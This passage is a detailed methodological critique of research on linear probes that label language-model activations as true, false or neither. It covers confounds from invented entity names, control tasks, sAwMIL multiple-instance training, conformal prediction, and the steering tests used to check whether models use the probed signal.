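Suppose a probe labels every statement with an invented name "neither" and guesses at random between "true" and "false" for the rest. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad score their probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This probe's expected MCC is about 0.42 on City Locations, 0.30 on Medical Indications and 0.55 on Word Definitions. It would therefore meet two of their five criteria for a valid probe, which require only a score above 0. One of the two, which they call selectivity, is supposed to show that a probe responds only to truth and falsehood.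 If the probe also had an ordinary true-false direction for the real names, it could score close to 1 without any third signal. It could even carry over from one dataset to another, because all three mark "neither" statements with invented names.

True and false statements don't have this problem, since both use the same set of real names. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) balances them exactly by giving each subject one true and one false completion. The false completion is the true completion of some other subject, so a name alone doesn't predict the label. "Neither" statements can't be balanced this way as long as their names appear nowhere else.

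The filters widen the gap between the real and invented names. The real cities all have at least 30,000 inhabitants, and half of them are the largest in the database. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad dropped drugs and diseases that occur in none of several widely used collections of text, which removes the real names that would be least familiar to a model. The web search also removed the invented names that looked most like real ones.

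The filters create a second difference between real and invented drug names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran every drug name through SciSpaCy, a program that marks biomedical terms. They kept a real name only if the program marked it as a chemical, and an invented name only if it did not. The rule for invented names discarded 185 of the 500, presumably the ones that sounded most like medicines. A probe could therefore pick out the neither statements in Medical Indications by detecting whether a name looks like a chemical, even if the model did not distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

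The probe might also memorise individual names. The 219 invented cities appear in 876 affirmative statements, so each city is in four pairs on average. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad keep each pair in one split but don't mention doing the same for each name. If a city has four pairs and each has a 55% chance of going to the training split, the chance that a city in a test pair also occurs in training is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. The invented countries recur even more often. The problem is smaller for Word Definitions, which has 3,305 invented nouns.

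### Can a model tell that a name is invented?

A confound matters only if the probe can detect it in the activations. Dies and colleagues tested how closely the invented names resemble real ones by counting letter pairs. The frequencies fall off from the most common pair to the rarest in roughly the same way for statements with real names and statements with invented ones. The two sets could still favor different pairs, but the generator copied its letter patterns from real names, so a crude detector of odd spelling probably wouldn't distinguish them well.

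Language models are far more sensitive to unfamiliar names than letter counts are. Dies and colleagues also measured the average probability that 21 models give to the tokens of the names in a statement. Names in true statements had the highest probability, followed by those in false statements, then those in statements about fictional things such as Bikini Bottom (discussed in the section on different kinds of "neither"). The invented names came last for nearly every model. This confirms that they are unfamiliar to the models despite their plausible spelling, as expected for words nobody has written before.

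When asked, the models can also classify such names as not real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured the probability two models gave to each of 156 people, places, companies and other things being real. The list included real things like Mount Everest, fictional ones like Narnia and made-up ones like Dornwick Plateau. Llama-3.3-70B put all but five on the correct side of 50%, and Qwen3-14B put all of them there. These are answers to direct questions, so they don't show that the same distinction is active when a model reads a sentence about Staakess. But they cast doubt on reading "neither" as an information gap, which requires that a model's information leave open whether Staakess exists. The section on steering discusses internal features that other researchers have found for known and unknown entities.

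Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call their invented entities "substitutes" for content that a model could not have learned. They acknowledge that the substitution needs validation, and they leave testing on facts from after the models were trained to future work. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) note that nobody can guarantee that the invented strings are absent from training data, and treat the statements as intentionally unfamiliar claims.

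Yet they count the model as suspending belief on any statement the probe classifies as "neither". They then measure a belief's stability by whether it survives when another statement is given, and these other statements include all those on which the model supposedly suspends belief. If the is-neither probe detects unfamiliar names, this test partly measures how well a belief about Riga holds up next to a sentence full of unfamiliar names. That may be worth measuring too, but it doesn't show how suspended belief affects stability.

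### Statements that would separate the explanations

Researchers can address this problem by testing the probe on new statements that have either unfamiliar names or missing information, but not both. They train the probe only on the original data, then check how it classifies the new statements.

Real but obscure places are the easiest to obtain, since GeoNames lists villages far below the limit of 30,000 inhabitants. The researcher first has to confirm that the model doesn't know where a village is, for instance by repeatedly asking it to choose the country from a list. Spelling can make this harder, because the model may guess correctly from a Latvian-sounding name. If the probe classifies statements about the unknown villages as "neither", it isn't relying on traces of the Markov chain. It may still be responding to unfamiliar names, because the names of small villages are also rare.

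Statements about events after the training data ends can be written without rare names. The models that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested came out in 2024. "It rained in Riga on 3 June 2026" contains only familiar words and is either true or false, but none of those models could have learned which. A detector of unfamiliar names should not label it "neither". A statement about a newly approved drug would not work, because the drug's name is also new. An old drug with a newly approved use has a familiar name, but the training data from before the approval may contain plenty of evidence against the statement.

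Pairs that mix a real name with an invented one are even more informative. A model has plenty of information that Riga is in Latvia, so it should have support for denying "The city of Riga is located in the country of Marbate". The statement needs the words "the country of" because without them Marbate might be an unknown district of Latvia. If the model has support for denying the statement but the probe still labels it "neither", the probe is probably reacting to the word "Marbate". The reverse pair, "The city of Staakess is located in Latvia", is less useful because every explanation allows the label "neither".

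A prompt can also supply the missing information. For example, it could begin "Staakess is a city in the country of Marbate. Norminsk is a city in the country of Jamoates." Given this prompt, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is true and "The city of Staakess is located in Jamoates" is false. Both statements repeat two names from the prompt, so a probe can't use repetition to separate them. "The city of Staakess lies on a river" would still be neither true nor false. This design puts the same invented names in all three classes, which the original data never do. However, a name may stop being unfamiliar to the model once the prompt has introduced it. A detector of unfamiliar names could then stop responding because the names have become familiar rather than because the statements have become true or false. A prompt that mentions the names without saying where the cities are would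 test whether repeating the names is enough to cause this.

The last control requires a new probe, trained only on the activation at the name in "The city of Staakess", before the sentence makes a claim. The existing is-neither probe won't work here, because its training lowers scores on everything before the completing part. If the new probe separates invented from real cities as well as the full probe separates neither statements from the others, the name alone is enough to explain the full probe's score. This wouldn't prove that the full probe uses the name. A model might represent its lack of information about Staakess as soon as it processes the name, and a genuine signal for lack of support could begin there.

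The table gives the answers each explanation predicts. The three explanations based on support (the middle of one axis, two absent support signals and a separate signal) share a column because they predict the same answers for all five controls. Distinguishing them requires the claim-free text described in the previous section.

| Control | Lack of support | Unfamiliar names | Traces of how the names were made |
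|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure real village, location unknown to the model | neither | neither, if the name is rare enough | not neither |
| Rain in Riga after the end of training | neither | not neither | not neither |
| Riga is in the country of Marbate | false | neither | neither |
| Staakess is in Marbate, as the prompt has stated | true | neither, unless the prompt makes the name familiar | neither |
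| New probe on the name alone | may succeed | succeeds | succeeds |

The scores of a probe that responded partly to missing support and partly to names would fall between the columns.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not run any of these five controls, and neither did Dies and colleagues in 2025 or 2026. The 2025 study came closest. In one experiment, its prompts began with 100 statements about invented places, which resembles defining the names in the prompt, but the models then judged true statements about real places. They stopped accepting about half of the true city statements they had accepted before, compared with about a quarter after statements about places from familiar fiction. This suggests that unfamiliar material disturbs a model's answers more than familiar fiction does, but it does not show what the is-neither probe detects.

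Dies and colleagues also fed the probe random activations with the same averages and spread as real ones. This control tests for statistical accidents in the activations, but it can't test the effect of names because the random activations contain none. The researchers concede that their analyses cannot fully separate familiarity from everything that goes with it.

The data from Dies and colleagues allow one further test without new statements. They made a second set of invented names by copying the letter patterns of fictional names, so "Eustapor" is modelled on names from fiction and "Norminsk" on names of real cities. A model has no information about either. If a new probe could separate the two sets, it would have to rely on their spelling or something that follows from it. Dies and colleagues trained probes that placed one set with the true statements and the other with the false ones,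 but they evaluated those probes only on true statements about real things.

### What random labels can show

A standard check on probes is to train them on labels that mean nothing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced this for probes of grammar. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains why this is needed. A probe can score well on parts of speech merely by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. The control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Selectivity, in Hewitt and Liang's sense, is then

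selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list control tasks as a related idea, but their own criterion of the same name doesn't involve one.

A control task for City Locations would give every city name a random label and keep that label throughout the data. This would be useful because most invented cities in the test split probably also occur in training, so a probe could memorise them. With thousands of dimensions and only 219 invented cities, even a linear probe could fit almost any assignment of labels to them. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy, but they tested parts of speech, and the result may not hold for such a short list of names. If the control probe did well on the test split, we would have to suspect that the original is-neither probe had memorised names too.

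A low score on the control task would not validate the original probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best a probe can do on a control task is memorise the training words and guess the rest. If the researcher kept every test name out of the training split, which is otherwise good practice, every probe would have to guess and would score low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control scores dropped substantially when researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. The score therefore depends both on the probe's capacity to memorise and on how easily the activations distinguish individual words.

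The more serious limitation is that a detector of unfamiliar names would pass the test. Suppose half the statements are neither true nor false, and a probe can detect only whether a name is invented. It scores 100% on the real task. On the control task, half the invented names have one random label and half the other, so it scores 50%. Its selectivity is therefore 50 percentage points, the maximum when guessing gives 50%. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Here, it would indicate only that the probe has learned something more general than a list of names, such as whether a name is unfamiliar.

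A better control shuffles the labels but preserves their relationship to the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict from an activation whether a model will solve a task. Such a probe could succeed by inferring the activation's position in the text, because some positions have higher success rates than others. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. A probe that uses only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, by an average of about 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

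One can apply this design to invented names by shuffling the is-neither labels among statements with invented names, and separately among statements with real names. But in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's data, every statement with an invented name is labeled "neither", and no statement with a real name is. Shuffling therefore leaves every label unchanged, so the difference between the real and control scores is exactly zero for any probe on any model. Getting a nonzero difference would require adding "neither" statements with real names, or true and false statements with invented names.

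## Training a probe with three answers

Even with well-balanced statements, what a probe's "neither" means depends on how researchers train it. A probe can learn "neither" from examples, or it can learn only "true" and "false" and give no single label when its confidence is low. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare both kinds of probe and have published their code and data.

### Choosing a layer and a token

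Each probe uses a single layer, and nobody knows in advance which layer is best, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train probes on layers throughout each model and report the one with the highest MCC. For their three-way probe, this layer was between a third and three quarters of the way through the model in 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The best layer can depend on the topic. In a Llama model fine-tuned on biomedical text, the best layer was 35% of the way through for drugs and 90% for cities.

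When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad test whether a probe transfers to a new topic, they report the highest MCC that any layer achieves on that topic. This can inflate the result, because some layers do well by luck and taking the maximum favours them. A replication should choose the layer using a held-back part of the training data, then test only that layer. It should also check how many layers each model has, because the published list of models gives Qwen-2.5-14B 38 layers, while the results include its layer 47.

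Most truth probes use the activation of the last token, usually the period. This works only if the model carries the relevant information forward to the period and the researcher knows where the statement ends. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a mean-difference probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B on a false statement inside a longer text. The probe correctly labelled the statement false at its period, but at the question mark that ended the text, its output was 0.95, which means "true". Their own probe therefore uses every token of a statement.

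### A statement as a bag of tokens

Training on every token is a problem because the labels apply to whole statements. The statement "Riga is in Latvia" is true, but it makes no sense to call the token "in" true.

Multiple-instance learning methods handle this situation by training on bags, which are sets of items with one label per bag. A positive bag contains at least one positive item, though the label doesn't identify which, and a negative bag contains none. Here, each statement is a bag and its token activations are the items. For the is-true probe, true statements are positive bags and all others are negative. For the is-neither probe, the neither statements are the positive bags.

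In *Multiple Instance Learning for Sparse Positive Bags*, Bunescu and Mooney (2007) developed a method for positive bags with few positive items. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's sAwMIL keeps that method's three stages and changes only the second. They use sAwMIL to train each of the three one-vs-all probes separately.

**Stage 1** trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to keep two classes apart by a margin. Every token of a negative bag is negative, so each one should score −1 or lower:

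**θ** · **h** + *b* ≤ −1 + *ξ*

The number *ξ* is zero or positive and measures how far the token breaks the rule. In a positive bag *B* with |*B*| tokens, at least one token should be positive. If exactly one has the label +1 and the other |*B*| − 1 have the label −1, the average label is

(1 − (|*B*| − 1)) / |*B*| = (2 − |*B*|) / |*B*|

The machine requires the bag's average score to reach this value:

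**θ** · (average of **h** over *B*) + *b* ≥ (2 − |*B*|) / |*B*| − *ξ*

The required average is −0.6 for five tokens and −0.8 for ten. It falls with length because one informative token has less effect on the average of a long statement. The machine then minimises

½|**θ**|² + *C* × (average *ξ* over negative tokens) + *C* × (average *ξ* over positive bags)

The first term keeps the margin wide, and *C* sets the penalty for breaking a rule. Tokens and bags are averaged separately, so the negative tokens don't dominate just because there are more of them.

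These rules pick out informative tokens. For example, the is-true probe's training data might include "Riga is in Latvia." as a positive bag and "Riga is in Estonia." as a negative one. If each word and period is one token, each bag has five tokens. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so "Riga", "is" and "in" have the same activations in both sentences. Every token in the negative bag must score −1 or lower, and the five scores in the positive bag must add up to at least −3. If the machine meets both requirements, the scores of the three shared tokens add up to at most −3, so those of "Latvia" and the period after it must add up to at least 0, while "Estonia" must score −1 or lower.

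Nothing forces the is-neither probe to give the early tokens low scores in this way. "Staakess" appears only in statements that are neither true nor false, so the machine can satisfy the rule for "Staakess is in Marbate" by raising the score of "Staakess" instead of "Marbate".

**Stage 2** gives each token its own label. The researcher uses the stage 1 machine to score every token in all the positive bags, and finds the score *q* that a share *η* of these tokens reach. This is the (1 − *η*) quantile. The new label of a token is

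- +1 if its score is at least *q* and it lies in the completing part;
- −1 otherwise.

*η* is the researcher's guess at the share of tokens that are informative. In Bunescu and Mooney's version, the label depends only on the score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added the condition about the completing part.

To illustrate stage 2 of the is-neither probe on one sentence with invented scores, suppose *η* = 0.4 and the quantile over all neither statements is −0.2.

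| Token | Stage 1 score | At least −0.2? | In the completing part? | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staakess | 0.3 | yes | no | −1 |
| is | −0.8 | no | no | −1 |
| in | −0.9 | no | no | −1 |
| Marbate | 0.5 | yes | yes | +1 |
| . | −0.6 | no | yes | −1 |

The five scores average −0.3, which is above the required −0.6. Two of the five tokens reach the quantile, but "Staakess" comes too early to count, so only "Marbate" gets a positive label. The share of positive labels can therefore be well below *η*. The table includes the period in the completing part. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give this part once as "Latvia" and once as "Latvia.", so a replication should state which it uses.

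**Stage 3** ignores the bags and trains an ordinary support vector machine on single tokens. Tokens from negative bags have the label −1, and tokens from positive bags have their new labels. With *y* for the label, the machine minimises

½|**θ**|² + *C* × (average of max(0, 1 − *y* × score) over all tokens)

A positive token with a score of 0.4 contributes a penalty of 0.6 to the average, and one with a score of 1 or more contributes nothing. Training produces the final direction **θ** and offset *b* of the one-vs-all probe.

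The final is-neither probe should therefore score "Marbate" high and "Staakess" low, although both names are invented. It could still do this by detecting unfamiliar country names, or unfamiliar names after the word "in".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a researcher can't know in advance which token carries the signal. A trained sAwMIL probe doesn't need this information, but stage 2 of training uses the position of the completing part. They also count it in the probe's favour that it labels no tokens before the completing part, but this is largely because all those tokens had the label −1 in training.

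### Joining the three probes

After training, each of the three probes scores every token of a new statement, and the highest token score becomes the statement's score. The three highest scores can come from different tokens. A softmax then turns them into probabilities. With *g*ₖ for the statement's score from probe *k*,

*z*ₖ = *a*ₖ*g*ₖ + *b*ₖ

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*ₜ) + exp(*z*𝒻) + exp(*z*ₙ))

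where t, 𝒻 and n stand for true, false and neither. The numbers *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ make the scores of three separately trained probes comparable, and they come from a regression on labelled statements.

Suppose the highest scores for "Tallinn is in Estonia." are 1.10 for is-true, −0.15 for is-false and −0.85 for is-neither. For simplicity, let every *a*ₖ be 1 and every *b*ₖ be 0. The exponentials of the scores are about 3.00, 0.86 and 0.43. Dividing each by their sum, 4.29, gives probabilities of 0.70 for "true", 0.20 for "false" and 0.10 for "neither".

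These numbers add up to 1, but far more or far fewer than 70% of the statements that the probe gives a 0.70 probability of being true might actually be true.

### From probabilities to a set of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the three probabilities with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad choose 90%, which they write as *α* = 0.1. The method first gives each possible label *y* a score for how badly it fits:

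score(*y*) = (1 − (*p*ᵧ − highest other *p*)) / 2

A label far ahead of the others scores near 0, and a label far behind scores near 1. For "Tallinn is in Estonia.", the scores are

- true: (1 − (0.70 − 0.20)) / 2 = 0.25
- false: (1 − (0.20 − 0.70)) / 2 = 0.75
- neither: (1 − (0.10 − 0.70)) / 2 = 0.80

To decide which scores are too high, the researcher turns to the calibration statements, which played no part in training. For each one, the researcher computes the score of its correct label. A possible label for the new statement then gets the value

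(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as its own) / (1 + number of calibration statements)

and enters the set if this value is above 0.1. With 19 calibration statements, one score at least as high gives 2/20 = 0.10, which is not enough, and two give 3/20 = 0.15, which is. So a label enters the set only if the second-highest calibration score is at least as high as its own.

| Second-highest calibration score | Labels in the set | Outcome |
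|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | abstention |
| 0.60 | true | "true" |
| 0.78 | true, false | abstention |
| 0.85 | true, false, neither | abstention |

Real calibration sets are larger. City Locations has 1,398 calibration statements, so a label needs at least 139 scores as high as its own.

The probabilities for "Tallinn is in Estonia." are the same in every row of the table, and only the probe's record on other statements changes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret an empty set as a sign that a statement is too unusual for any of the classes, but with this formula, an empty set shows only that the leading label is ahead by less than correct labels usually are.

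The method leaves the right label out of the set it outputs for about 10% of statements, however accurate the probe is. If a probe always ranks the right label first, any set without that label is empty, so even this probe abstains on about 10% of statements.

The 90% is an average over all statements, so the rate can differ between classes. On the city statements, sAwMIL abstained on 9% to 19% of the true and of the false statements, depending on the model, but on at most 2% of the neither statements. The neither statements make up 24% of this dataset, so if the set contains the right label for nearly all of them, it needs to contain the right label for only about 87% of the others to reach 90% overall.

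The guarantee also assumes that the calibration and test statements are exchangeable, meaning that swapping statements between the two groups would make no statistical difference. A random split of one dataset roughly satisfies this assumption, but a change of topic violates it. If a researcher calibrates a probe on cities and tests it on drugs, the set may contain the right label far less than 90% of the time, and the researcher couldn't detect this from the calibration data. Testing on a new kind of statement that is neither true nor false causes the same problem. Even when the assumption holds, the "right" label is the one the researcher assigned, so 90% coverage doesn't show that the model's own information supports those labels.

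### When "neither" only means "unsure"

Conformal prediction can also make a true-false probe give a third answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do this with three probes trained only on true and false statements, and calibrated on such statements too. The method assigns each new statement a set of possible labels, and they count the statement as "neither" whenever that set doesn't contain exactly one label.

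Here exp(−*y* × *s*) measures how badly a label fits a statement, where *s* is the probe's score for the statement and *y* is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". The product *y* × *s* is positive if the statement is on the correct side of the cut-off for that label, and it increases with distance on that side. Let *m* be the value such that this product is at least *m* for about 90% of the calibration statements. The set then contains "true" if *s* is at least *m*, and "false" if *s* is at most −*m*.

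Suppose the probe is accurate and *m* = 0.5. A statement with a score of 0.3 gets an empty set of labels, because 0.3 is below 0.5 but above −0.5. If the probe is less accurate and *m* = −0.5, the same statement gets both labels. In both cases, every statement with a score between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as "neither". A statement with a score of 5 gets the label "true", however strange it is.

For such a probe, "neither" is therefore a band around the middle of the true-false line, and its width depends only on how well the probe separates true statements from false ones. If the probe classifies exactly 90% of the calibration statements correctly, *m* is zero and the band disappears. The probe then labels almost nothing "neither", even if the model has a strong signal for missing information.

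A statement can also fall into the band because the probe separates truth from falsehood poorly. The statement that Lima is in the United States might fall there because the model has information about two places called Lima, not because it lacks information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad similarly argue that an output of 0.5 from earlier probes may mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't distinguish the classes. Adding conformal prediction to a true-false probe doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

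These probes are still useful for testing the one-axis explanation. If most statements that are neither true nor false score far from the cut-off, that is evidence against the explanation, at least for the direction the probe uses.

In sAwMIL, "neither" and abstention are separate outcomes. The probe labels a statement "neither" if the statement resembles the "neither" examples in the training data, and abstains if its set of predicted labels is empty or has several labels.

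### The comparison methods

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare sAwMIL with five other methods. The mean-difference probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. It then multiplies this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which statements of the same class vary a lot.

The truth-and-polarity probe, based on the work of Bürger and colleagues, reduces each activation to two numbers, its position along a truth direction and its position along a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, then uses these numbers to classify the statement as true or false.

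The supervised PCA probe also compresses the activations before it applies logistic regression. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions along which data vary most. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's version adds the variation within the classes to the variation between them and keeps the directions where the sum is largest. But this sum is almost exactly the total variation, so the truth labels have little influence on which directions it keeps.

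The three-class last-token machine combines three one-vs-all support vector machines using the same softmax as sAwMIL. It is trained on only the last token of each statement, without relabelling.

The last method is a multiple-choice prompt with six numbered options. Option 1 means that the statement is correct and option 2 that it is incorrect, while options 3 and 4 both count as "neither". Options 5 and 6 check whether the model follows the instructions. One of them, for example, describes the statement as true, false and neither all at once. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad read off the probability of each number as the model's next token:

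P(neither) = P("3") + P("4")

If the first four options have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the result is "neither" with 0.35, even though "1" is the most probable single answer. If most of the probability falls on options 5 and 6 or on other tokens, the model's response counts as an abstention. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tried reworded prompts and shuffled options, but their main results use the original prompt.

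| Method | Tokens used in training | Neither statements in training? | Source of the answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | last | no | no single label in the set |
| Truth and polarity | last | no | no single label in the set |
| Supervised PCA | last | no | no single label in the set |
| Three-class last-token machine | last | yes | trained class |
| sAwMIL | all | yes | trained class |
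| Multiple-choice prompt | no training | no | options 3 and 4 |

The three true-false probes were trained without any neither statements, so it would not be surprising if they recognised such statements less well than sAwMIL does. A comparison of how well the methods find truth should use only true and false statements. The mean-difference probe could also have a third class average, for neither statements, which would allow a comparison of how well the methods recognise those.

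The scoring also favours sAwMIL. If a true-false probe has low confidence on a true statement, the result counts as a wrong "neither", whereas sAwMIL abstains. In the transfer tests with conformal prediction, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compute sAwMIL's MCC only on the statements it labels. The last-token machine has no conformal prediction, so it has to label every statement.

The last-token support vector machine is the fairest available comparison for sAwMIL, because both train on the same neither statements. But sAwMIL also trains on the tokens before the completing part, as negative examples, and uses the position of the completing part. To test whether multiple-instance learning itself helps, one would train an ordinary support vector machine on all tokens and give every token in the completing part its statement's label, which none of the six methods does.

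Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also test the last-token probes on whole statements, using the highest score of any token. A poor result here is weak evidence against those probes, because they were never trained on words like "city" and "of".

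## Steering: whether the model uses the signal

A probe can accurately read information that the model never uses. After "The city of Riga is in Latvia", a probe might recover the sentence's length, even if the model's prediction of the next word doesn't depend on it. A signal for "neither" could likewise be a by-product that the model doesn't use.

Suppose a later layer multiplies the activation **h** by a matrix **W**. If a researcher first adds *α***θ** to the activation, the layer computes

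**W**(**h** + *α***θ**) = **Wh** + *α***Wθ**

If **Wθ** is zero, shifting activations along **θ** changes nothing, even if a probe classifies statements well along that direction. Real layers do more than multiply by one matrix, but a direction still affects the output only if later layers respond to it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, citing the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, therefore require that a probe be accurate and that moving activations along its direction change the model's output predictably.

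Adding a direction tests whether it can influence the output. To test whether the model needs it, one has to remove it:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **θ** / |**θ**|²) **θ**

Removing the component of **h** = (2, 1) along **θ** = (1, −1) gives **h**′ = **h** − ½**θ** = (1.5, 1.5), because **h** · **θ** is 1 and the squared length of **θ** is 2. If the model still gives the same answers with **h**′, it does not need that direction to produce them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add and subtract directions but do not remove them.

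### Comparing the right ending with a random one

In their 2026 test, Contrastive Token Intervention, they run the model on "The city of Riga is in" once with a probe's direction added to the activation of "in" and once with it subtracted. Each time, they measure how far the log-probability of an ending has moved:

change = log P(ending, steered) − log P(ending, unsteered)

A change of 0.69 means that the ending has become twice as probable. Measuring it for both the right ending and a random one yields four numbers per statement. These are invented:

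| Ending | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Latvia" | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Random tokens | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The effect is the difference between two differences:

(0.6 − (−0.9)) − (0.2 − (−0.1)) = 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2

Subtracting the second difference removes any effect the shift has equally on all endings. Since e^1.2 is about 3.3, adding the direction instead of subtracting it makes "Latvia" 3.3 times as probable relative to the random ending.

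Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a regression to estimate this effect over many statements in each of the five layers where the probe has the highest MCC. They report the layer with the median effect, so that one unusual layer doesn't determine the result. They count a combination of model and dataset as a success if the effect differs significantly from zero after correcting for the number of tests.

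The strength of the shift is *α* = *dσ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on the calibration data and the dose *d* is 1 or 3. If **θ** has length 1, *σ* is the spread of the activations along **θ**, so doses are comparable across probes. Otherwise, the formula amplifies differences in the length of **θ**. For example, doubling both **θ** and the offset *b* leaves every label unchanged but doubles the scores, *σ* and *α*, so the shift *α***θ** becomes four times as long. A replication should scale **θ** to length 1 before computing *σ*.

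The effects were still correlated with *σ* after this calibration. To compare probes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore divide each effect by the residual standard deviation of its regression, take the absolute value and pool the results over all 48 combinations of model and dataset.

| Probe | Effect at dose 1 | Successes at dose 1 | Effect at dose 3 (95% interval) | Successes at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
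| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.350 | 33 of 48 | 0.439 (0.357 to 0.520) | 41 of 48 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.329 | 32 of 48 | 0.411 (0.332 to 0.491) | 40 of 48 |
| Three-class last-token machine, is-true | 0.253 | 28 of 48 | 0.334 (0.267 to 0.402) | 34 of 48 |
| Mean difference | 0.068 | 7 of 48 | 0.155 (0.116 to 0.193) | 24 of 48 |

sAwMIL has the largest effect, but its interval overlaps almost entirely with that of the truth-and-polarity probe, which succeeds in only one combination fewer. That probe never sees a neither statement in training. A researcher can therefore find a direction that steers about as well without any third class, so these results don't support the existence of a third signal. Nor do they test it directly, because the only directions that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take from the two three-class probes are the is-true ones.

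### What a success can hide

The normalised effect measures a change relative to its variation, so it reflects how consistent the change is, not how large. A direction that raised the log-probability of every right ending by almost the same tiny amount could get a high value. We therefore can't tell from an effect of 0.439 how much more probable "Latvia" became.

Taking absolute values also keeps the pooled effect above zero when a direction does nothing, because chance errors count as positive whatever their sign. With 700 statements and independent errors, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.06, and the mean-difference probe's effect at the lower dose is only slightly larger, at 0.068.

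The test counts a consistent decrease in the probability of the true ending as a success, as well as a consistent increase, although one would expect adding an is-true direction to raise it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had already found in 2025 that the same kind of shift raised the probability of the right ending at some layers and lowered it at others, which they attribute to complex interactions within the layers.

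The position of the shift may contribute. The is-true probe learns to give a high score to "Latvia" at the end of a true statement and a low score to "in". Shifting the activation of "in" along the is-true direction makes it resemble the activation of a word that has just completed a true claim. A full stop usually follows such a word, not "Latvia". If later layers respond to this resemblance, the shift could make "Latvia" less probable even though the direction does represent truth.

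The unsteered probabilities cancel out of the difference of differences, so steering can count as a success even if adding and subtracting the direction don't have opposite effects. Suppose adding the direction lowers the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.2, subtracting the direction lowers it by 1.4, and neither changes the log-probability of the random ending. The effect is again 1.2, although both shifts make the right answer less likely.

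General damage to the model can also produce an effect if subtracting a direction does more damage than adding it, or the reverse. For example, if adding a direction does nothing, but subtracting it disrupts the model so that "Latvia" loses 1.0 and the random ending gains 0.5, the effect is (0 + 1.0) − (0 − 0.5) = 1.5, even though the direction may have nothing to do with truth. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how often this happens, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only along the directions of the four probes. The mean-difference probe's weak results do suggest that not every direction works.

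Random tokens are also a weak comparison, because they rarely form the name of a country. A direction that makes countries in general more probable after "in" would therefore pass the test. "Estonia" would be a better control than random tokens, because it is a country similar to "Latvia" but changes whether the statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raised a similar concern in 2025, suggesting that steering with their city probes might be changing the "cityness" of a statement.

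### Steering along is-false

The 2025 version used a different test and included the is-false direction. For each true statement, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the plain probability of the right ending before and after the shift. A statement counted as a success if adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, and if adding it had the same effect as on most other statements. The average success rate was 80.1% for is-true and 76.2% for is-false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left is-neither out of the steering "for simplicity".

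Both averages are optimistic because they exclude every combination of model and dataset that failed the test and, for the rest, use the layer with the highest success rate. Both versions of Gemma-2-9B failed, and in them adding and subtracting the direction moved the probability of the right ending the same way. Some experiments with Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-7B also failed.

The 2025 safeguard against general damage was also weak because it compared absolute changes in probability. It required the probability of the right ending to change more, on average, than the probability of a random ending. If "Latvia" goes from 0.40 to 0.41 while a random ending goes from one in a hundred million to one in a million, "Latvia" has changed far more in absolute terms, although the random ending has become a hundred times as probable. The 2026 version corrects this by using log-probabilities.

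Negated statements also made the 2025 test hard to interpret. The test used all true statements in the test split, about half of which contain "not". Almost any country truthfully completes "The city of Riga is not located in", so a drop in the probability of the dataset's country doesn't mean that the model has moved towards a false answer.

Even a clean steering result for is-false would not establish a separate signal for falsehood, because is-false could be is-true reversed. In that case, adding is-false would be the same as subtracting is-true, and both signals would steer equally well. To establish a separate signal, researchers would have to show that adding is-false has effects that subtracting is-true does not.

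The layers that classified best were not reliably the ones that steered best, especially in models without chat training. The best layers for the two tasks matched most closely in the Llama chat models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concluded that a model doesn't necessarily rely on the truth signal when it chooses the next token, or that the connection may not be linear.

### Features for known and unknown entities

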